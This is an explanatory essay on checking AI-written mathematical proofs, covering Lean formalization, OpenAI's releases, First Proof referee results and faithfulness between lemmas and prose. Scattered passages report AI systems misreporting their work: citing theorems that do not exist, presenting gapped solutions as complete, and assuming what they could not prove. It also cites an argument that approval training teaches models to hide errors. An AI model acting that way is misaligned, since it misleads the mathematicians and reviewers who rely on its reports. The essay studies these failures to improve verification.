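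The most instructive revision was to a paper on symplectic geometry, the geometry behind classical mechanics. OpenAI had formalized the main result in Lean, and that result stood. The paper also made a stronger claim that nobody had formalized, which OpenAI had to correct. The revision therefore mattered only to people who had relied on the stronger claim.

The example fits what one would expect of partial formalization, but it is a single paper.

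### Papers that depend on other papers

Some of the most striking October results depend on other results from the same day. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The corresponding question for fractions remained open, and OpenAI's paper answers that no method exists for them either.

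Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release that no one had confirmed at the time. One is a "2-converse" theorem about elliptic curves, and the other is a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture at the prime 2. Even if Lean had checked the 62 pages with both results assumed, an error in either of the other two papers could invalidate the proof, as happened with the Weil classes.

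A chain is much safer when the result at its base has been formalized. The release included a proof that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues describe a nine-line formal statement for the zeta function that uses Mathlib's own definition, and report that someone outside OpenAI had replicated the check. Four other papers in the release cite the result. Since November, any of them that need it have been able to use Alpöge's stronger theorems instead.

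Citations alone are a poor guide to these chains. *What the Machine Invented* notes that the 7/8 paper cites another OpenAI paper, on cubic first moments, but does not use it. The same study found a family with no Lean code that relies on an unrefereed outside paper from August 2026. Finding a prose proof's real dependencies takes careful reading, whereas Lean can list every earlier result that a formal proof uses.

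### The ten results from August

The August release was smaller and more uniform. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page collection with Lean proofs for all ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument.

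The code passes the simplest checks. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files contain no `sorry`, declared axiom or native evaluation. The repository also contains comparator challenges, where `sorry` is expected and does appear. Its metadata lists twelve statements as "agent-reviewed", so a person still had reason to compare them with the papers.

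There is also a small technical reason to rerun the proofs. The repository version that Sienicki and Sienicki examined specifies Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for the July 2026 kernel bug. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit the bug, but compiling them under a Lean version with the fix would remove the doubt.

Sienicki and Sienicki's audit covers the written proofs. By late August they had gathered 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no surviving, confirmed error of substance in any main result. The depth of checking varied a lot, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. For Chapter 1, a reviewer independently recovered the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki also organized the reviews and contributed to them, so their audit is not independent.

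One alarming objection turned out to be a mistake by the reviewers. Chapter 6 is about playing many rounds of a game whose players share quantum entanglement. Write Wᵢ for the event of winning round i, and W_D for winning every round in a set D. A lemma in the chapter uses the condition

(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds outside D and the bar over Wᵢ means losing. The condition says that, after winning the rounds in D, the players still have an average chance of more than δ of losing one of the others. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to be about winning. An early audit, to which Sienicki and Sienicki themselves contributed, objected that the lemma had its condition backwards. This was a reasonable criticism of the altered formula, which may even have a counterexample. They withdrew it after looking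 at the typeset page.

The reservation about Chapter 8 remains. The chapter proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, that a convex shape in n dimensions has volume at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n! if its center of mass is at the origin and its interior contains no other integer point. In the plane, the bound is 9/2.

Two assessments of the chapter found no confirmed error but disagreed about the writing. One recommended minor revision, while the other recommended major revision because several analytic passages, including a limiting argument and the conditions needed for a positivity result, were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete".

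That verdict is about the prose, since Lean has accepted a formal version of the theorem. If the Lean code follows the chapter closely, it may contain the steps the prose leaves out.

### Support from later work

Other mathematicians soon built on several of the August results, though their papers support OpenAI's to different degrees. Chapter 7 shows that it is hard to find even an approximate answer to the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. Under standard assumptions, OpenAI ruled out efficient approximation within a factor of n^(1/400) in n dimensions. Song later improved the exponent to almost 1/8. If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, which would then hold even if the proof in Chapter 7 were flawed.

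Two later papers reused the mechanism of Chapter 3's proof to construct new non-sofic groups, which are roughly groups that can't be approximated by permutations of finite sets. This required understanding the mechanism, but neither paper checks the chapter line by line. Liu's work on Ehrhart's conjecture gives Chapter 8 less support, because it determines when the volume bound is an equality but does not verify the proof of the bound.

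Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported objections to the papers' academic rigor, including missing credit for earlier work.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The most direct challenge to a formalized result concerns Chapter 4. Every group has an algebra of operators called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that different groups cannot share an algebra if they satisfy two conditions, known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family of different groups that satisfy both conditions and share an algebra.

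J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted an objection within a day. According to the Chinese news report *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026), he traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. ICC requires every element x except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. An element that commutes with everything has only one conjugate, itself. Nielsen argues that the original group has such elements besides the identity, and that the ICC lemmas in the code apply to a different object, obtained from the group by a duality transformation.

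Nielsen also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compiled. Unless the kernel has a bug, two Lean proofs without extra axioms can't prove contradictory facts about the same group under the same definitions. So if both sets of code are sound, they must differ in a definition or in the group they describe.

梦晨's report gives three possible explanations: the code may define property (T) incorrectly, it may prove a condition for part of the group and treat it as proved for the whole group, or its group may not be the one described in the accompanying document. The kernel should rule out the second, as long as the final theorem is stated for the whole group. The third would be an error in the written account, but the formal theorem would still refute the conjecture. Only the first would undermine the formal result.

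Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Nielsen. The one assessment of Chapter 4 in the Sienicki audit found the main construction sound. There is also separate reason to think the conjecture is false, since Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently constructed a pair of groups that refutes it. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon an abstract of Nielsen's paper that still included the sentence "The conjecture remains open." Zhou's example is good evidence against that claim, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's groups have the properties claimed for them, and it is only one pair, whereas OpenAI claims an infinite family.

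### What a comparison can show

The main theorems of formalized papers are probably more reliable, given what Lean's kernel checks, but the October withdrawals add almost no evidence for this. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, but the withdrawals came from one error, so they count as roughly one observation. About 58% of the 722 papers had no formal proof of their main result, so an error landing on a paper at random would have hit such a paper about 58% of the time, even if formalization made no difference.

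OpenAI did not choose at random which papers to formalize. Some subjects are much harder to express in Lean than others. Buzzard notes that Mathlib still lacks the cycle class map, which is needed to state the Hodge conjecture. The withdrawn papers come from the same area, so they were unlikely to be formalized whether or not they contained a mistake. Any errors that OpenAI fixed while formalizing a paper would also be missing from the public record.

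The number of withdrawals and revisions is an even worse guide to how many papers contain errors. OpenAI changed 17 papers, or 2.4%, in the first day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of the 11 OpenAI preprints it refereed, including ones on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and on distances between points in the plane. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

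If the 11 preprints were a random sample, this would suggest that at least three-quarters of OpenAI's papers contain such a mistake. They were not random, since each claimed progress on a central problem, but the difference from the first-day figure of 2.4% is still large. That figure was low mostly because people had read so little of the papers by then.

A clean report from an AI reviewer may also be weak evidence that a proof is correct. The same notes describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro repaired a major error, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three further reviews. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

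These findings do not yet show how much formalization helps, because the report on the 11 preprints does not separate mistakes in formalized steps from mistakes elsewhere. Sending formalized and unformalized papers from the same field to the same reviewers would allow a fairer comparison, provided the reviewers recorded errors in the prose separately from errors that affect the theorem.

Mathematicians have meanwhile checked one October result by proving it again. OpenAI had released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of zero of certain L-functions, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on November 5 that people were competing to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford worked out a particularly elegant version in conversation with Astra, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, reduced the argument to three pages, which is short enough for a number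 theorist to check by hand.

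## Whether errors fall in the steps experts flag

Formalizing only the steps that experts doubt makes sense only if their doubts help predict where the errors are. The concentration hypothesis is that steps experts mark as hard or suspicious contain more errors, on average, than other steps. For example, if experts mark 10% of the steps in a collection of proofs and those steps contain 30% of the errors, that is three times the share expected from marking steps at random.

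Even when the ratio is high, the other steps can contain most of the errors. Suppose one step of a 20-step proof has a 10% chance of containing an error and the other nineteen have a 1% chance each. The riskiest step then accounts for about 34% of the expected errors, almost seven times its share of the steps, but the other nineteen account for about two-thirds.

The hypothesis is hard to test because experts have to flag steps before anyone knows where the errors are. Once a step is known to be wrong, it's easy to say that it always looked difficult. People also find more errors where they look harder, so a list of known errors probably makes experts' doubts seem to predict errors better than they do.

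### Wiles's gap and a step nobody doubted

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One part used a recent method of Kolyvagin and Flach to bound the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. Earlier that year Wiles had asked his Princeton colleague Nicholas Katz to check this part, and Katz had attended a lecture course on it without finding a mistake. That summer Katz refereed the same part of the manuscript line by line and sent Wiles questions. One question in August exposed a gap that Wiles could not close. He and Richard Taylor found a way around it in September 1994.

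The gap in Wiles's proof was in the part he had been worried about, which supports the hypothesis that errors fall in the steps experts flag. But an expert had already checked that part and missed the gap, so a second reading may not be enough to settle a doubt.

By contrast, the false inequality in Shchur's paper on the Morse lemma was in a routine step that nobody seems to have doubted before the formalization.

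*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a larger collection of human errors, drawn from 100 mathematics preprints whose authors later disclosed 109 errors. In one preprint, the proof of Lemma 5 ignored one of two equations that define a set, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. In another, a reader found a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, though the main results survived. Both errors were in lemmas, but the collection doesn't record which steps authors or referees had doubted beforehand, so neither error counts for or against the hypothesis.

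### What the First Proof referees found

The best evidence on AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February, with encrypted answers, and OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said five of its attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and community analysis. It did not say which step was wrong, so the announcement doesn't show whether the error was in a step that looked difficult.

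The second batch produced much better data. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new problems in May and June. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each. The editors passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

The referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. The editors' explanations of the 22 failures largely match this complaint. The table groups the failures by main fault, which takes some judgment because several solutions had more than one.

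| Main fault | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Central step asserted without proof, or credited to a source that does not support it | 8 |
| Openly incomplete | 5 |
| Different problem, weaker theorem or wrong definition | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 3 |
| Other false claims, or gaps in lemmas and calculations | 3 |

Formalizing a doubted step would help little with the openly incomplete solutions or those that addressed a different problem. A wrong answer must come from a false step somewhere, but the editors did not always identify it. That leaves 11 solutions in the first and last groups, eight of which failed at the step the whole argument depended on. The editors attributed none of the 22 failures to an isolated slip in an otherwise routine calculation.

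In seven of those eight solutions, a citation took the place of the missing argument. To prove a result in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted an almost identical theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. For a problem in probability, the model relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. Referees noted that a slightly weaker form of one of these lemmas would imply an open conjecture.

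In a third, subtler example, the problem was to show that a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. The difference matters because the exceptional starting points have probability zero under one invariant measure, but a second could be concentrated entirely on them. ChatGPT had called this the "key point" in its solution.

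These cases are a problem for the policy of assuming published results, which otherwise works well for human papers. If somebody had formalized the metric geometry solution and declared the cited result as an axiom, Lean would have accepted the rest, even though the axiom contained nearly the whole theorem. A reader of an AI proof should therefore count a citation as a doubtful step if the cited result supplies most of the proof.

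### Did anyone predict the difficult steps?

First Proof partly guards against hindsight, because the contributors described the difficulty of their problems before the tests. For problem 8, about tropical linear spaces, they listed three steps: see that the answer is yes, construct a map, and verify that the map is well defined. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps but only a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification.

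No system solved the problem. One argued for the wrong answer, and the other three solutions had major gaps. Barkallah and colleagues later turned some of the referee reports into a list of errors. In one entry for problem 8, a system claimed "without calculation or argument" that the map in its solution reversed the required relations. The contributors had expected this kind of verification to cause trouble.

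The contributors were less accurate at predicting which whole problems would be hard for AI. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, had taken its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, but two of the three systems that submitted a solution produced one that referees considered essentially flawless. The contributors of problem 8 had expected an advanced graduate student to be able to solve it. Experts may therefore be better at finding the weak point in a given proof than at predicting whether an AI system will solve the problem, though two problems are not much evidence for this.

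The systems have also improved. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in the October batch, and that ProofCouncil, a program that calls several AI models repeatedly and checks their work, solved nine. Each solved two more than in the second batch, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because the problems and scoring changed.

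Stronger systems may make different errors. The errors that the AI checker OSVerify found in OpenAI's preprints did not change the main conclusions. If such repairable errors are now typical, those in the central steps may be a smaller share of all errors than they were in June.

### Error types in larger collections

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of proof writing, sorts failed proofs by type of error. The table combines some of its smaller categories.

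| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy or misread problem | 41 (44%) | 48 (27%) |
| Unjustified assumption or misapplied theorem | 12 (13%) | 17 (10%) |
| Unjustified leap | 13 (14%) | 41 (23%) |
| False mathematical fact | 8 (9%) | 18 (10%) |
| Circular reasoning | 4 (4%) | 11 (6%) |
| Calculation | 1 (1%) | 11 (6%) |
| Incomplete argument or wrong internal reference | 2 (2%) | 18 (10%) |
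| Other | 13 (14%) | 13 (7%) |
| Total | 94 | 177 |

Calculation errors were rare, especially for GPT-5.5. In *IMProofBench* (2025), where the people who wrote the research-level questions also graded the answers, 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers contained logical errors. All other kinds of error stayed below 20%. Earlier models were much worse at routine work. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) cites findings that ChatGPT made computational errors in 36% of algebra problems, and that its errors were unrelated to problem complexity.

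These numbers are a reason to spend less effort rechecking calculations, but they are little help in locating errors. A wrong strategy may not be confined to any single step. An unjustified leap could be in the hardest lemma or after the word "clearly", and neither benchmark's categories distinguish these cases.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example of an unjustified step that looks routine. In an AI solution to an olympiad problem, an earlier lemma showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the non-zero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. An expert looking for the difficult part of the proof could easily miss this error, because the solution seems only to be reusing an earlier result.

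External citations need separate treatment, because checking that they exist catches only some mistakes. *QED* (2026) reports that a "high percentage" of citations in research-level proofs by strong models had some fault when no dedicated program checked them. But *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) found almost nothing suspicious in the citations for two First Proof questions, even though all five Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs it examined for those questions had the wrong answer.

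Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models lack the central ideas of a proof or fail to use them in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* The models had to prove guarantees for 34 path-planning methods, and the best model succeeded on about 26% without help. Giving the models the key lemmas from the original papers helped more than telling them the correct guarantee or asking for step-by-step reasoning. This fits the First Proof pattern, in which a proof often breaks down where it needs a lemma that the model does not have.

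Some datasets can't be used to estimate where errors naturally fall. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses 77 proofs, 71 of which contain deliberately planted errors. Logical gaps account for 35% of the proofs, partly because they were the easiest errors to control. *FaithSieve* (2026) tests whether a grader can find the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable. This is a sensible test of a grader, but a dataset that records only first errors will undercount errors in later steps.

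### Can an AI reviewer mark the right steps?

The closest thing to a measurement of the hypothesis used an AI model in place of the expert. Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 solutions on which the referees agreed from the second First Proof batch. Thirteen were flawed and three were correct, and the referees had identified 24 errors in total.

The method rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 then checks each module separately. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors referees had identified, and 77% of its objections matched one of those errors. When the same model reviewed the whole proof directly, it found 54% of the errors, and the share of its objections that matched was about the same as with modules.

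These rates imply only one or two objections per solution, yet the passages objected to contained about two-thirds of the known errors, which is probably a very high concentration. But a specific objection is stronger evidence of an error than a feeling that a step looks hard. The sample also leaves out solutions on which referees disagreed, which may have had the most subtle errors.

Performance was worse on the human preprints, where a smaller model missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) found that models could check a flaw in a published paper once someone suspected where it was, but did not decide on their own that a result was wrong.

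AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and confirmed errors in 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and marked it wrong for omitting a case that the statement did not require.

### Fluent prose and hidden gaps

People may be worse at flagging the faulty steps in AI proofs than in human ones because the writing contains fewer clues. A human author who is unsure of a step may slow down, hedge or ask a colleague about it, whereas AI prose can be equally fluent throughout. *The AI Research Assistant* quotes an early finding that ChatGPT "almost never expressed any form of uncertainty", even when it was completely wrong.

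That finding no longer holds in general. Five of the failed solutions in the second First Proof batch were openly incomplete. In the third batch, which penalized wrong answers, Anthropic's system Siege declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It solved three of the other five. An admission of doubt is therefore useful, but a solution without one can still be wrong. ChatGPT described its solution with the misquoted "almost every" theorem as complete and unconditional.

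The amount of detail may be a better clue to errors than tone. In one solution to problem 8, referees found long explanations of easy material, then a single vague paragraph where the main justification should have been. Readers could look for such places, although nobody has measured how often they contain errors.

Training could also make this clue less reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI systems on human approval selects for work that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors would then be the ones reviewers tend to miss. The mathematician Daniel Litt makes a similar complaint about current models in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, saying that they "are not very honest". If models often hide a crucial mistake inside a tedious calculation, as some mathematicians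 suspect, formalizing only the conceptually hardest step would miss it.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader's mistakes included giving credit to proofs that only looked complete and treating fatal gaps as minor omissions. But the grader was not generous overall, since it scored proofs too high by more than a point in 10.8% of cases and too low in 12.2%. These results show that a model could earn undeserved credit by hiding a gap, but not that training on such grades has taught models to do so.

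### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

No published study seems to test directly whether errors concentrate in the steps experts flag. A good test would start with recent AI proofs from several fields, divided into steps of similar size. Before anyone checked the proofs, specialists would mark the steps they would formalize first and explain why. They should not see a model's objections beforehand. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) used a model to highlight potential issues for its human graders, which may help with grading but would influence which steps people doubt.

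A second group would check every step without knowing which ones the first group had marked. Ideally they would formalize the written argument faithfully, since a Lean proof by another route could bypass an error. They would record every error, including those after the first, and classify each by whether it occurred in a central idea, a calculation, a citation or a step dismissed as obvious. They would also note whether it made the theorem false, required a new argument or needed only a small correction. Researchers could then compare the specialists' choices with random choices and with those of an AI reviewer.

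A study might not need a very large sample. If specialists marked 10% of the steps and these contained 30% of the errors, 24 independent errors would be enough to detect the difference about 75% of the time. Errors in solutions to the same problem are not independent, so a real study would need more. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) provides AI solutions and referee reports that could be used in a pilot, where new specialists would mark steps before reading the reports. The pilot's main weakness would be that the original referees may have looked hardest at the steps they already doubted.

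The study should also record how long each step takes to formalize. In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, the obvious steps took longest, so even if such steps contained many of the errors, formalizing them might find fewer errors per hour than formalizing the steps experts doubted.

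## Whether a checked lemma supports the prose that uses it

Even if an expert formalizes the right lemma and Lean accepts its proof, the written argument can still fail where it uses the lemma, because that step may need more than the lemma provides. Lean would catch this error in a complete formal proof, where it checks each use of a lemma as well as the lemma itself. In a partial formalization, the use often stays in prose, so a reader has to catch the error.

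A checked lemma that proves less than the prose needs can leave the theorem without a proof. This can be more serious than the differences between paper and code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the code proved the whole theorem, so only the written argument was in doubt.

### A bound for each function or one bound for all

Suppose a paper studies functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and its Lemma 3 states that each of them is bounded, meaning that for every n there is a number C such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ C for every x. The authors prove this lemma in Lean but leave the next line in prose: "By Lemma 3, |fₙ(x)/n| ≤ C/n, so fₙ(x)/n tends to 0 as n grows."

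That line needs a single C that works for every n, but the lemma allows a different C for each n. For example, let fₙ be the constant function with value n. Each fₙ is bounded, with C = n, so the lemma holds, but no single C bounds them all. The conclusion also fails, because fₙ(x)/n = 1 for every n ≥ 1.

The notation hides the mistake. If the lemma used Cₙ, the next line would contain Cₙ/n, and a reader would probably ask how fast Cₙ grows.

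The usual checks don't help here. The lemma is true, its proof is complete, and the Lean statement matches the printed one. To expose the fault, somebody has to formalize the line that applies the lemma:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (f : ℕ → ℝ → ℝ)
    (each : ∀ n, ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x, |f n x| ≤ C) :
    ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n x, |f n x| ≤ C :=
  each
```

Here `each` is Lemma 3, and the last line uses it as a proof that a common bound exists. Lean rejects this with a type mismatch because C must be given before any n is available, while `each` gives a bound only for a particular n. Using `each 0` gives a bound for f₀, but Lean then requires a proof that it also works for f₁, f₂ and the rest. No proof can succeed, because there is no common bound when fₙ is the constant function n.

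There may have been a good reason to expect a common bound. If there were only finitely many functions, the largest of their individual bounds would work. If the functions were continuous linear operators on a complete normed space, and the set of their values at each vector was bounded, the Banach–Steinhaus theorem would give a common bound on their norms. Formalizing this step in Lean would require stating which reason was used.

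AI systems also make this kind of mistake in translation. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) found an AI translation of the Banach–Steinhaus theorem with the quantifiers of its conclusion in the wrong order. They also show how a swap can make a theorem trivial. In the extreme value theorem, a single point x has to satisfy f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the statement instead begins "for every y there is an x", one can prove it by taking x = y. That version would not support a written argument that uses "the point where f is largest".

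### Boundary cases and Lean's conventions

Lean defines a/0 as 0, so a lemma about a quotient can be true in a case where the prose cannot use it. Suppose the lemma is |a/b| ≤ C, and the prose multiplies by |b| to get |a| ≤ C|b|. When b = 0, the lemma holds for every a, but the second inequality is false unless a is also 0. A reader who has only the ordinary meaning of a/b in mind would assume that the lemma had ruled out b = 0.

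The course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe a project that builds the standard functions on a calculator from the single operation exp(x) − log(y). For positive x, √x equals exp(½ log x). Lean defines log 0 as 0, so at x = 0 this formula gives exp(0) = 1, although √0 = 0.

The project handled the boundary case x = 0 by proving that for every x ≥ 0 there is a formula whose value is √x, with one formula for x = 0 and another for positive x. The theorem is sound, but the fix changed the order of the quantifiers, so the formula can now depend on x. The result therefore does not support a paper that needs a single formula for every x.

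### Definitions and hypotheses

A lemma can also use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how AI systems formalized a theorem about plasmas in 10 days under one mathematician's supervision. Under the theorem's conditions, a plasma in a steady state has the same density everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field.

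The formal theorem assumed `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`, which was supposed to mean that the functions had derivatives of every order. In Mathlib it means the stronger condition that they are analytic, so that a power series represents each function near every point. The theorem would not have applied to a solution that was smooth but not analytic. Neither Ilin nor the AI agent had noticed. Sébastien Gouëzel, who had earlier found the mistake in the Morse lemma paper, spotted the error after the project was announced, in the only line he had checked. The corrected theorem needs at most three derivatives, so it covers more cases than Ilin had intended.

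The same project shows how easily a lemma can acquire conditions that its users never check. Its agent, like Paper2Lean's, tended to assume what it could not prove, and by the fourth day the main theorem had 42 hypotheses. Ilin told the agent to leave a `sorry` instead, and the final theorem has 12. One of them limits how quickly the particle distribution can change with velocity, relative to the distribution's size. The assumption that the distribution decays rapidly does not imply this limit, so anyone who applies the theorem to such a distribution still has to check it.

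In the worst case, nothing satisfies the lemma's hypotheses. The lecture notes prove in Lean that if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd. The theorem is correct but useless, because no p satisfies both conditions. In a research paper, the contradiction could be spread over several definitions. Ilin ruled out such a contradiction by proving that the plasma's known equilibrium satisfies every hypothesis. This shows that the theorem applies to something, but not that it applies to the objects in the next line of the prose.

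*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports a related fault in a formalization that used another proof assistant. An AI agent stated assumptions about a constant before defining it. Later code could have applied these assumptions to arbitrary terms and derived a contradiction, the same risk a faulty axiom poses. The agent's proofs did not do this, and a review found the fault.

### Lemmas written for one proof

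Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, examined what an AI-written formalization contains besides its main theorem. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which states that a space's cohomology groups, certain algebraic measurements of the space, are zero above its dimension. They wrote the Lean statement by hand using only Mathlib's definitions, then gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. In nine active days, it produced about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`.

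One of the two, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. The agent had written 62 definitions, and the reviewer thought it had done only one properly. Most of the others were too narrow, duplicated something in Mathlib or had misleading names, though they were not false. One definition's name referred to cohomology, but the definition had nothing to do with it.

The review also found lemmas that were weaker than one would expect. In several places the agent had set out to prove that x = y, but the rest of its proof needed only "if x = 0, then y = 0", so it proved that instead. This was harmless to the main theorem, because Lean checked that the weaker lemma was enough. But someone who used the lemma from the repository to support a written proof could easily assume that it established x = y.

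Agents spent another two weeks responding to the review. They made all the specific changes to theorem statements that the reviewer had requested, but they found almost no other statements to generalize, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. This evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, who mainly assessed whether other people could reuse the code. It is still a good reason to read a lemma's exact statement before relying on it, even when the lemma comes from a correct and complete formal proof.

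### Comparing the code with the paper

LeanTrail, the tool Venturim and colleagues built for their comparison of papers and repositories, automates part of this reading. For each definition, lemma or theorem in a paper, it retrieves up to 20 possible counterparts from the Lean code, and an AI model judges whether any of them states the same result. The model's instructions cover most of the faults above. They require it to match every hypothesis in the code with one in the paper and vice versa, look inside the project's own definitions, check what each constant may depend on, and check whether the hypotheses can all hold at once. A separate program checks for `sorry`, so a mistake by the model cannot cause an unfinished proof to be reported as finished.

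On 98 items that two people had labelled, LeanTrail assigned the right status to 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half of the items had no counterpart, and the tool almost never got those wrong, which raised its overall accuracy. On the other 48 items, it was right about 84% of the time with either model.

When Gemini labeled an item fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it identified only about half of the fully formalized items, often because it flagged differences that the human annotators considered unimportant. GPT-6 Sol seems the better choice for an audit, because a false assurance could hide a gap, which is worse than the extra reading a false alarm causes. But only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these rates are rough.

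Garg checks EconCSLib's statements by translating them from Lean back into ordinary mathematics, as Theo does with its axioms. A further audit covers how the statements fit together, because checking them one at a time had missed changes in meaning between one statement and the next. Garg reports that errors in matching statements were the most common problem in the process. Sometimes the code assumed a claim it was supposed to prove.

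All of these checks used OpenAI's Codex, which also wrote the code, so a check could repeat a mistake made in the translation. Garg also built a page where people can compare each Lean statement with the paper and record whether they match. By July 2026, people had reviewed 10 of the 27 statements in one paper and none in the other 23 papers, or about 1% of the library's 865 statements. Part of the difficulty is finding people who can judge the statements. Garg says he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, is right.

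EconCSLib collects a paper's definitions and main statements in one short file, so that nobody has to read the supporting lemmas. This makes sense when the whole proof is formal. If part of the proof is in prose, readers also have to check every lemma that the prose uses.

Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately introduced errors into Lean statements and measured how well such methods detect them. Their own method tests what follows from a statement. For example, a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. If a translation leaves out "closed", it implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false. The table shows the share of errors each method caught when it wrongly flagged about 3% of correct statements.

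| Method | Order of quantifiers | Missing hypothesis | Wrong type of object | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the statement | 46% | 62% | 18% | 41% |
| Back-translation | 66% | 61% | 40% | 59% |
| Ask an AI model directly | 74% | 67% | 42% | 63% |
| Test the consequences | 94% | 93% | 66% | 90% |

Errors in the type of object, such as Lean reading 1/7 as division of natural numbers, were the hardest for all four methods to detect. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. On 384 translations by an AI system, the method that tests consequences agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

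### Testing whether two formal statements are equivalent

If a statement already has a trusted Lean version, a new translation can be tested by proving in Lean that the two are equivalent, as *ProofBridge* (2025) does. This test can accept a wrong translation. *SemantEq* (2026) explains that a prover can prove P and Q separately and then conclude P ↔ Q, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Any two proved theorems therefore pass the test, including the trivial version of the extreme value theorem and the real one.

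The test therefore becomes less useful as AI provers improve. In *SemantEq*'s experiments, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of non-equivalent statements under two of the four prompts. Testing consequences has the same weakness in principle, since a true statement implies every other provable statement. Mohammad and Sheikh give the prover 30 seconds per question, and a stronger prover might make two true theorems harder to tell apart.

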